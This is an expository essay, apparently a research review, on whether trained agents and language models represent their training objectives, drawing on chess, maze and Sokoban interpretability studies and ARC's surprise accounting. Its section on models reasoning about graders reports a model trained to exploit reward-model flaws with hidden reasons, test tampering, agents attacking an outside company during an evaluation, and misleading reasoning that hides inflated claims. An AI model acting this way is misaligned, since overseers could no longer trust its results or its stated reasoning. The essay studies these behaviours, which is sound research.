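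Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

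and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that someone usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that knows about this will go left. It will also go left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If both change at once, it should go right again.

We can also find out what the mouse's goal is. The mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. But it would still respond to changes in where the cheese was, even if getting the cheese had no further effects. So the cheese is the goal, and being on the right-hand square is only a means to it. However, the answer depends on what we include in the analysis. If we recorded the mouse's position but not the cheese, the position would look like the goal. Similarly, a researcher who never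 considered reward could conclude that an agent wanted exits when it actually wanted reward.

A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would probably have made a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in most reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

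The maze agent fits this description well. A different reward would have changed what training produced, but changing the reward after training has no effect on the agent, so the objective doesn't guide the agent while it acts.

Kenton and colleagues think we should often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Someone who explains behaviour by the heuristic alone can accept this and still point out that, in the thermostat's case, only the designers would be adapting to anything. We can use the definition to identify where the objective has its effect, but not to decide whether an explanation of the network's current action must include the creation process.

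Even the agent that looks for the exit would usually fail this test. It turns left when it sees the exit on the left, but this is the same policy applied to a different maze. If the designer swapped the controls, so that choosing "left" moved it to the right, it would keep choosing wrongly. A network that fails the test may therefore still represent an objective.

Language models complicate this because they can respond to new information. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that their actions now have different consequences, and we can tell a language model the same thing in its prompt. If the model then chooses a different action for that reason, it has adapted much as the mouse does, although its weights haven't changed.

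### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a good setting for studying whether a network plans, because we know what one kind of planning would look like there. A player can choose a move by working out what would follow from it, or by relying on how the board looks now. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The program normally uses this network to search through thousands of possible continuations. The researchers removed the search and gave the network one board at a time, so any looking ahead had to happen inside its 15 layers.

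They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of these, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

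The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move ended, 61 squares remained. Even the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

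They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The head has a separate number for each pair of squares. Setting the number for this pair to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This typically reduced the log odds more than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

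Finally, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate model used to read information from a network's activations. It predicted where the third move would end with 92% accuracy. The same type of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's own training can't fully explain the 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this to the fifth and seventh moves and reports evidence that the network can consider more than one continuation. The probe became less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seems to be near the network's limit. The importance of the future squares also depended heavily on the set of puzzles used. Jenner and colleagues had warned that they chose unusually complicated positions, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

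This is good evidence that the network does more than react to the current position. But it isn't evidence that the network represents its training objective. The researchers who built this version of Leela trained it to copy the choices of the search program running with an earlier network. For each position, the loss on its choice of move is

L = −Σ_a v(a) log p(a)

where v(a) is the share of the search's attention that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gives to that move. Winning doesn't appear in this formula. If the search played badly, a network that copied it exactly would still have the lowest possible loss. Looking ahead lowers the loss because the search looks ahead too, and that helps to explain why training produced it. What the researchers found inside the network, however, was information about future moves, not about the search or how closely the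 network matched it.

### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Look-ahead does not always determine the network's choice, so we can't always explain a move by saying that the network worked out it was best. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by working out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first partway through the network but not at the end. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and found 8,648 that met strict conditions, one of which was that the network preferred the correct later moves if someone played the first one for it.

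Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. The network also has an output that predicts who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles this output gave the correct move a better chance of winning than the move the network chose.

The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. When they altered the network's activations to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Preferring safety is a sensible heuristic because giving away pieces is usually a mistake, but in these positions it led the network to discard a better move it had already found.

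Sandmann and colleagues found that the training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the search did not share the network's preference for safe moves here. The network's look-ahead also supported the correct move, but the network played a different one. Both the look-ahead and the preference for safe moves came from training on that objective. Someone who knew only the objective would have expected the network to play the correct move, and so would someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the network's choice.

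### Plans that aim at something else

Researchers have found planning in Sokoban as well as in chess. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until they are all on marked squares. Thinking ahead helps, because a careless push can leave a box stuck in a corner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for planning in an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a built-in program for searching through moves. The researchers trained probes for concepts that a plan would need, such as which way the agent will push a box, then altered those concepts inside the network to see whether the agent changed its route. The agent did form these plans and act on them. The paper also examines how the internal plans and the planning-like behaviour emerged together during training.

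A network that plans must have a goal, but that goal may not be what training rewarded. Suppose the designer builds larger mazes with many forks, and 95 of the 100 exits are beside the right-hand wall. An agent could do very well by learning to work out the shortest route to that wall, avoiding dead ends. We might find the whole route encoded in its activations before it took a step, and if we altered the encoded route, the agent might follow the new one. None of this would show that the agent was planning to reach the exit. In a maze with the exit on the left, it would still plan a route to the right-hand wall.

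To find out what a plan aims at, we have to alter the goal itself. Mini and colleagues came close when they changed the activations that tracked the cheese, and the mouse set off for a different part of the maze. But the mouse might still have been using the cheese as a landmark for something else. We would have to observe it in many different mazes to tell.

### Models that reason about their graders

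Language models are more likely than mice to represent something close to their training objective, since they can read about how developers train them. Developers often use a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to try to get high scores from reward models. They first trained it on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws without revealing its reasons.

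The model went on to exploit other flaws that it had only read about. This could be predicted from the description "it does whatever it believes reward models like", but not from a list of habits that training had reinforced. The objective and the learned habits would have led to different acts here, and the model followed the objective. Four teams who didn't know how the researchers had trained the model then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included attacks on its behaviour, searches of its training data and examination of its activations.

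This experiment shows that a network can have a represented objective very similar to a training score, and that outsiders can sometimes find it. But the researchers planted the idea deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such an objective. The flaws were also fictional, and the model pursued a reward it had read about, which isn't quite the same as the quantity that had changed its weights.

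Some evidence also comes from models that nobody designed this way. OpenAI researchers gave a reasoning model programming problems that it could appear to solve by tampering with the tests. When they rewarded it only for results, it wrote openly and briefly about the tampering. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that some agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

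A model that tampers with tests clearly isn't aiming at a working program, but it could be aiming either at passing the tests or at the reward for passing them. Tampering alone therefore doesn't show that a model seeks reward. Turner's distinction between finding an unintended way to score well and seeking reward for its own sake applies here. Researchers could separate the two aims by credibly telling a model that it will get no reward for passing the tests this time. Only a model aiming at the reward would then stop trying to pass them. It may be hard to make this message credible to a model that has often seen tests before.

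### Reasoning with no present use

Much of this evidence comes from what models write before they answer, and that text can be a poor guide to how they reach the answer. In 2025, AI safety researchers trained a language model to approve or deny loan applications according to a secret rule, for example one based on nationality. The model learned the rule by trial and error, writing out its reasoning each time. When the researchers then made the trained model answer without writing out its reasoning, it was slightly less accurate but usually gave the same answer.

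*Vestigial reasoning* is text like this that the model learned to write in training but no longer needs. When a model writes some reasoning and then gives a well-rewarded answer, training makes both more likely, even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. Later, the model may learn to reach the answer without writing anything. Writing the reasoning still doesn't lower the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to stop. A penalty for long answers would probably remove much of it, but might also lead the model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words.

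The same process can produce misleading reasoning. Suppose the secret rule is to approve people whose income is *negative* after expenses. A model that mentions income will usually draw the sensible but wrong conclusion and lose reward. Training therefore favours reasoning about something else, while the model still learns to use income. In an informal experiment on expense claims, a model got more reward for larger claims but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and inflate the numbers, and it still inflated them when the experimenter deleted the reasoning.

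This account of vestigial reasoning is still tentative, but it matters for both tests. If a model writes that it wants to satisfy its grader, the sentence may be there because similar sentences preceded good scores during training. The training history would then explain why the model writes the sentence, which would itself have no bearing on the answer. Researchers can check this by removing or changing the text and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

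### Whether internal findings need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't learn what a language model believes, wants or intends just by looking inside it. Researchers usually look for an internal state with the features we would expect of a belief or a desire, but other states may have the same features. A probe that seems to detect whether the model takes a sentence to be true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it, because the two nearly always go together in the examples. One such probe worked on ordinary sentences but failed on sentences containing "not".

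Another of Friedman and Duede's examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept her client's story for the purposes of the trial without believing it. In court, the story guides what she says just as a belief would. To tell whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does elsewhere, such as whether she would lend the client money. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such fine distinctions.

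Friedman and Duede also borrow an argument from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and scientists first studied them by applying signals across the whole fish. The scientists realised only after watching the fish catch prey that prey produces much more local signals. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that we should start from how a system behaves in a wide range of circumstances. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

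The objection applies directly to represented objectives. Suppose a probe finds activations in a maze agent that track the exit. If daylight always comes through the exits, the activations might track brightness instead. Probing the agent in more such mazes would not show which one they track, so we would have to build a maze with a dark exit and a bright dead end. The chess network gives some support to this worry, since the evidence for look-ahead varied so much between sets of puzzles.

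However, behaviour needs interpreting too. Sandmann and colleagues had to look at Leela's intermediate layers to discover that it had found a checkmate and then discarded it. Someone who saw only the move it played would naturally conclude that it had never found the checkmate, and giving it more puzzles would show only that it often misses sacrifices. Likewise, three maze agents whose goals are exits, reward or some distant aim could behave identically in every maze we thought to build.

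The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that interpretability researchers don't have to rely on probes. Sandmann and colleagues predicted how the network's behaviour would change when they weakened the preference for safety, and then tested the prediction. It could easily have failed, since the network might have gone on playing quiet moves. Jenner and colleagues ran similar experiments on single squares. These look much like severe tests, although they covered a narrow range of positions. Friedman and Duede would probably not object strongly, since they accept that work on a model's internals can be valuable and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation.

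Using both methods together seems a better way to find out whether an objective guides a network than arguing about which comes first. With the maze agent, we could alter the activations that track the exit in mazes where the exit is dark, or where a sign the agent has learned to read means that the exit gives no reward. If the agent went wherever the altered activations indicated in every case, we would have good reason to say that it was trying to reach exits, and we would know that it wasn't doing so for the reward.

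## Measuring what the objective adds to an explanation

Suppose someone already knows an agent's learned heuristic. We could try to measure how much better they would understand the agent's behaviour if they also learned its training objective. We would need the same unit for the length of an explanation and for what it leaves unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes measuring both in bits.

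### Counting surprise

One bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. In general, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits.

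The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. Pointing out all the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

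That explanation is a proof, but ARC doesn't require one. A *heuristic explanation*, as ARC uses the term, may assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ("Heuristic" here describes the reasoning, not a rule inside a network.) *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before working any of them out, we should guess that they add up to 20 × 4.5 = 90. Once we learn that the digit from √101 is 5, we should guess 90.5, although the true total is 78.

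### Where training comes in

ARC's *AlgZoo* says that explaining a trained network amounts to estimating its loss from its structure, without trying examples. The training objective is therefore part of what ARC wants to explain, but the explanation can consist entirely of facts about the weights.

ARC also uses training to decide when an explanation is good enough. It counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. (Picking the best of about a million random networks would be roughly 20 bits.) One of ARC's networks has ten parameters and computes which of two numbers is smaller, with about one error in 13,000. In ARC's explanation, the signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits of surprise, and four comparisons add 4 more. Two pairs of coefficients are also equal to within one part in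 2,048, a coincidence that adds about 22 bits and brings the total to 40. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

For larger networks, ARC hopes to build the explanation by gradient descent while the network trains. It expects this to be necessary because the explanation has to account for how training optimised the network, including any backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). The explanation would describe how the network's parts produce its score, not the history of its training. Even so, this approach comes close to the view that an explanation must include the training objective.

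### Obstacles to ARC's approach

So far the method works only for tiny networks. ARC has not been able to fully explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. Its researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a better network by hand, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the one they had built.

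The theory also has problems. The last gate in the circuit counts as 1 bit only because ARC considered two types of gate. With eight types, it would have counted as 3. ARC's researchers acknowledge that the range of alternatives is arbitrary and that they haven't solved this. Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and they tried to make this precise by requiring the errors to average zero over many problems. For one simple type of problem, they proved that computing a linear estimator (a weighted sum of simpler estimates) that meets this requirement is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They conjecture that other estimators that meet it are also too hard to compute. ARC then rejected this version of the principle and left open how to state it correctly.

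A former ARC researcher has raised a different difficulty, which is deciding what an explanation may take for granted. It has to take some regularities for granted. When a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama", for example, there is little to explain beyond the fact that the two words went together in the training text. But an explanation shouldn't assume that a model behaves well when asked to, because a deceptive model would pass the same tests. Defenders of ARC reply that training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, so a good way of scoring explanations might make the same distinction. The critic is not persuaded, because the explanation would have to reveal a deception even if the deception made no difference to the model's loss.

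The same critic points out that explanations by goals are easy to give and can be dangerous. We can expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job. But suppose a competent AI system has the goal of making a diamond appear on a vault's security cameras. We can correctly predict that the cameras will show a diamond, whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. An explanation by the objective can therefore leave very little surprise and still omit what we most need to know, in this case which of the two the system is doing.

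### A second maze agent

We can use the two-part total to compare explanations of a maze agent's moves. In this invented example, the agent turns right at 950 of 1,000 junctions and left at the other 50, unlike the one that always turns right. With no explanation, we treat left and right as equally likely, so each turn takes one bit to record and the total is 1,000 bits.

Assume that it costs 20 bits to state "turn right", including how often the agent does so. If a rule predicts a share p of n moves correctly, the surprise left is

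n × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

which is 286 bits for n = 1,000 and p = 0.95. Assume also that it costs 40 bits to add that training rewarded the agent for reaching exits, and that the predictions then match 990 of the moves. That would leave 81 bits. We could instead add a second heuristic, "turn left if the exit is visible there", for 25 bits, and assume that it matches just as many moves.

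| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Turn right" | 20 | 286 | 306 |
| "Turn right" and the objective | 60 | 81 | 141 |
| "Turn right" and the second heuristic | 45 | 81 | 126 |

Adding the objective to "turn right" reduces the total number of bits considerably, but adding the second heuristic reduces it more. The objective becomes the better addition if we have to explain two agents whose exceptions differ. Suppose the other agent turns left when it hears an echo from an exit on that side. The two agents then need separate second heuristics, which take 50 bits together, while a single statement of the objective still takes 40. With either explanation, 81 bits of surprise remain for each agent, and "turn right" takes 20 bits for both. The total is 232 bits with the heuristics and 222 with the objective.

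We chose these bit counts, and how many bits a statement takes depends on what the audience already knows. The designer knows what she rewarded, so stating the objective to her takes no bits. For her, the explanation that uses the objective is shorter even with one agent, at 101 bits compared with 126. For someone who had never heard of training, stating the objective might take far more than 40 bits.

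The assumption that the objective gives 990 correct predictions is more doubtful, because the reward alone doesn't specify what the agent can detect, and stating that would take extra bits. But the objective can be less accurate and still be worth including. At 40 bits, it lowers the total for "turn right" as long as the predictions match at least 960 moves.

The number of moves matters too. With 100 junctions and the same proportions, "turn right" alone has the lowest total, 49 bits, because there are too few exceptions to justify a longer explanation. If the two agents had shared one second heuristic, it would have taken 25 bits for both, and the heuristics would again have had a lower total than the objective.

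This calculation also shows a limit of the screening-off argument. A complete list of the weights predicts every move exactly, so adding the objective can't improve the predictions. But if the agent has 1,000 weights and each takes 8 bits to write down, the list takes 8,000 bits, far more than the total with no explanation. The objective can still be useful to someone who wants a shorter explanation than the full list.

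ARC would score the agent somewhat differently. The calculation rewards any short description of the moves. "It always outputs TRUE" is a very short description of the circuit's outputs, but ARC treats it as the fact to be explained. Similarly, ARC would want to know which features of the weights make the agent turn right so often. Whether a heuristic counts as an explanation or as something that needs one depends on which of these totals we use.

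### Explanatory virtues

We might want more from an explanation than a low total. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right. To help researchers choose between such explanations, the paper collects *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

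One virtue is accuracy, the probability that the explanation gives to the data we have. Another, fruitfulness, is the probability it gives to data that nobody used in making it. Simplicity can mean positing few entities, having a short description or being the output of a short program, and these can rank explanations differently. An explanation E of data x is *hard to vary* if small edits to it can't increase

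log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the total from the maze calculation with a minus sign. So "turn right" is easy to vary if adding a second heuristic counts as a small edit, because the addition reduces the total from 306 to 126.

The virtue that most favours the objective is *co-explanation*, which measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

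log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

Suppose a designer trains ten agents in the same mazes, and all ten turn right. We know the reward made each agent turn towards the side with most exits, but we don't know which side that was. We would give each agent a probability of 1/2 of turning right. The probability that all ten turn right would also be 1/2, since they should all turn the same way. Multiplying the ten separate probabilities gives 1/1,024. Since 1/2 is 512 times that, the co-explanation is log₂(512), or 9 bits. A list of ten heuristics, each saying that one agent turns right, has a co-explanation of zero because it treats the agents separately. However, the list is more accurate, since it gives the observed turns a probability of 1.

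Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanatory virtues can conflict, but they don't say how to weigh accuracy against co-explanation. They think interpretability researchers have neglected some of the virtues. In their assessment of four methods, circuit explanations do well on accuracy but badly on unifying different behaviours and appealing to general laws. They compare researchers who only catalogue a network's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved. They are most hopeful about *compact proofs*, which turn an explanation into a guarantee that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Compact proofs are based only on the finished network, so they can show that a mechanism works well without showing why training produced it.

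### Changing what the agent meets in training

The research organisation Timaeus has studied how training forms the mechanisms of a small agent, a mouse in an 11 × 11 grid that gets more reward the faster it reaches the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The mouse usually goes through three phases. At first it moves up or left at random, whatever it sees. Then it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is.

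Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, explain this order by a trade-off. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the highest possible expected reward and the reward it actually expects to get. After n episodes, an idealised learner favours weights with a low value of

n × regret + λ log n

where λ measures complexity, roughly how exactly the weights have to be set to keep the regret low. Suppose that heading for the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 10, and heading for the cheese has no regret but a complexity of 50. The learner prefers the corner until about 3,200 episodes and the cheese after that. Elliott and colleagues proved their result for this idealised learner, not for gradient descent. But when they trained real networks, regret fell sharply and their estimate of complexity rose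 sharply at the same moments, as the theory predicts. If this is right, the objective explains why the mouse eventually stops heading for the corner, but we also need complexity to explain why it started.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, then looked at how the parts of this network depend on particular training situations. A *susceptibility* estimates how the complexity of one part would change if training included slightly more of one starting position. The researchers sample many small variations of the trained weights, favouring those with low regret, and compute

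susceptibility = −Cov(regret from varying only this part, regret from this start − average regret)

A positive value means that more of this starting position would make the part more complex, and a negative value means it would make the part simpler. *Structural Inference* (Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same technique on a small language model to measure how the model's parts respond to more computer code or legal text.

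From some starting positions, a mouse that went to the corner, as in the first phase, would end up one square from the cheese. In these positions, the cheese was next to the corner and the mouse was on the top row or against the left wall. Elliott and colleagues guessed that these near misses helped the mouse learn to go to the cheese. When they removed these positions from training, only 67% of 100 runs reached the final phase, compared with 91% of 105 ordinary runs. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner made little difference, with 89% reaching it. The reward for reaching the cheese was the same throughout, so an explanation that cited only the reward would miss the drop from 91% to 67%.

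At the beginning of the final phase, the mouse reaches the cheese about equally well from every starting position, but the susceptibilities form two clusters. One is for positions from which going to the corner already took the mouse to the cheese, and the other is for the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps its old, simple method for the first group and uses a new one for the second. As training continues, the clusters move together and the estimated complexity falls, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changes.

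To check whether the clusters reflect a real difference in the mechanism, the researchers pushed the network's activations towards those it would have had with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse. They measured how strong a push it took to stop the mouse from choosing a move towards the cheese. They mainly used mice trained with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. About 79% of 101 such runs also treated one or two directions differently from the others, and the starting weights largely determined which. In 76% of the runs they tested, the mouse was harder to divert in those special directions, at least when they pushed in the network's last layer before the output. Training with extra starts to the right of the cheese also made "right" the only special direction more often, in 60 of 100 runs when 20% of the starts were of this type, compared with about 15% of runs without them.

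The idea that the final mechanism preserves the old heuristic was less well supported. Mice that skipped the corner-seeking phase resisted pushes more unevenly than mice that went through it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the idea were true. Mice that spent longer in that phase did have more distinct clusters at the end of training, but mostly because they entered the final phase later and had less time to simplify. So susceptibilities can show which training situations a mechanism depends on, but they are not yet a reliable record of the heuristics a network used before.

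### Tracing a behaviour to training data

Susceptibilities concern types of situation, while *data attribution* looks for the individual training records that strengthened or weakened a behaviour. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, point out that we must first specify the behaviour. A music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of requests has a problem, although any single play may be fine. They define a behaviour as a number m calculated from an agent's action probabilities. For a maze agent, m could be its average probability of turning right in a fixed set of left-exit mazes.

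If m changes smoothly with the weights, we can estimate how much each training record changed it. With the REINFORCE update, a record in which the agent took action a in situation s and received reward R changes m by about

η R ∇m · ∇log π(a | s)

Suppose an agent can't see the exit and starts out turning right half the time, with a single weight controlling this probability. A rewarded right turn then raises m by 0.125η, a rewarded left turn lowers it by the same amount, and unrewarded turns have no effect. In the original 100 training mazes, the agent can expect 47.5 rewarded right turns and 2.5 rewarded left turns, so the right turns have 19 times as much influence on m. In this calculation, the reward affects m only through the situations in which the agent received it.

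It also covers only the start of training. As the agent turns right more often, it produces more records of right turns, so the early records have an indirect influence that this sum leaves out. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting data attribution to behaviours but have not implemented the method, so the accuracy of its estimates is not yet known. Researchers could test them as in the mouse experiment, by removing the records with the highest estimated influence, training a new agent and checking whether the behaviour became weaker.
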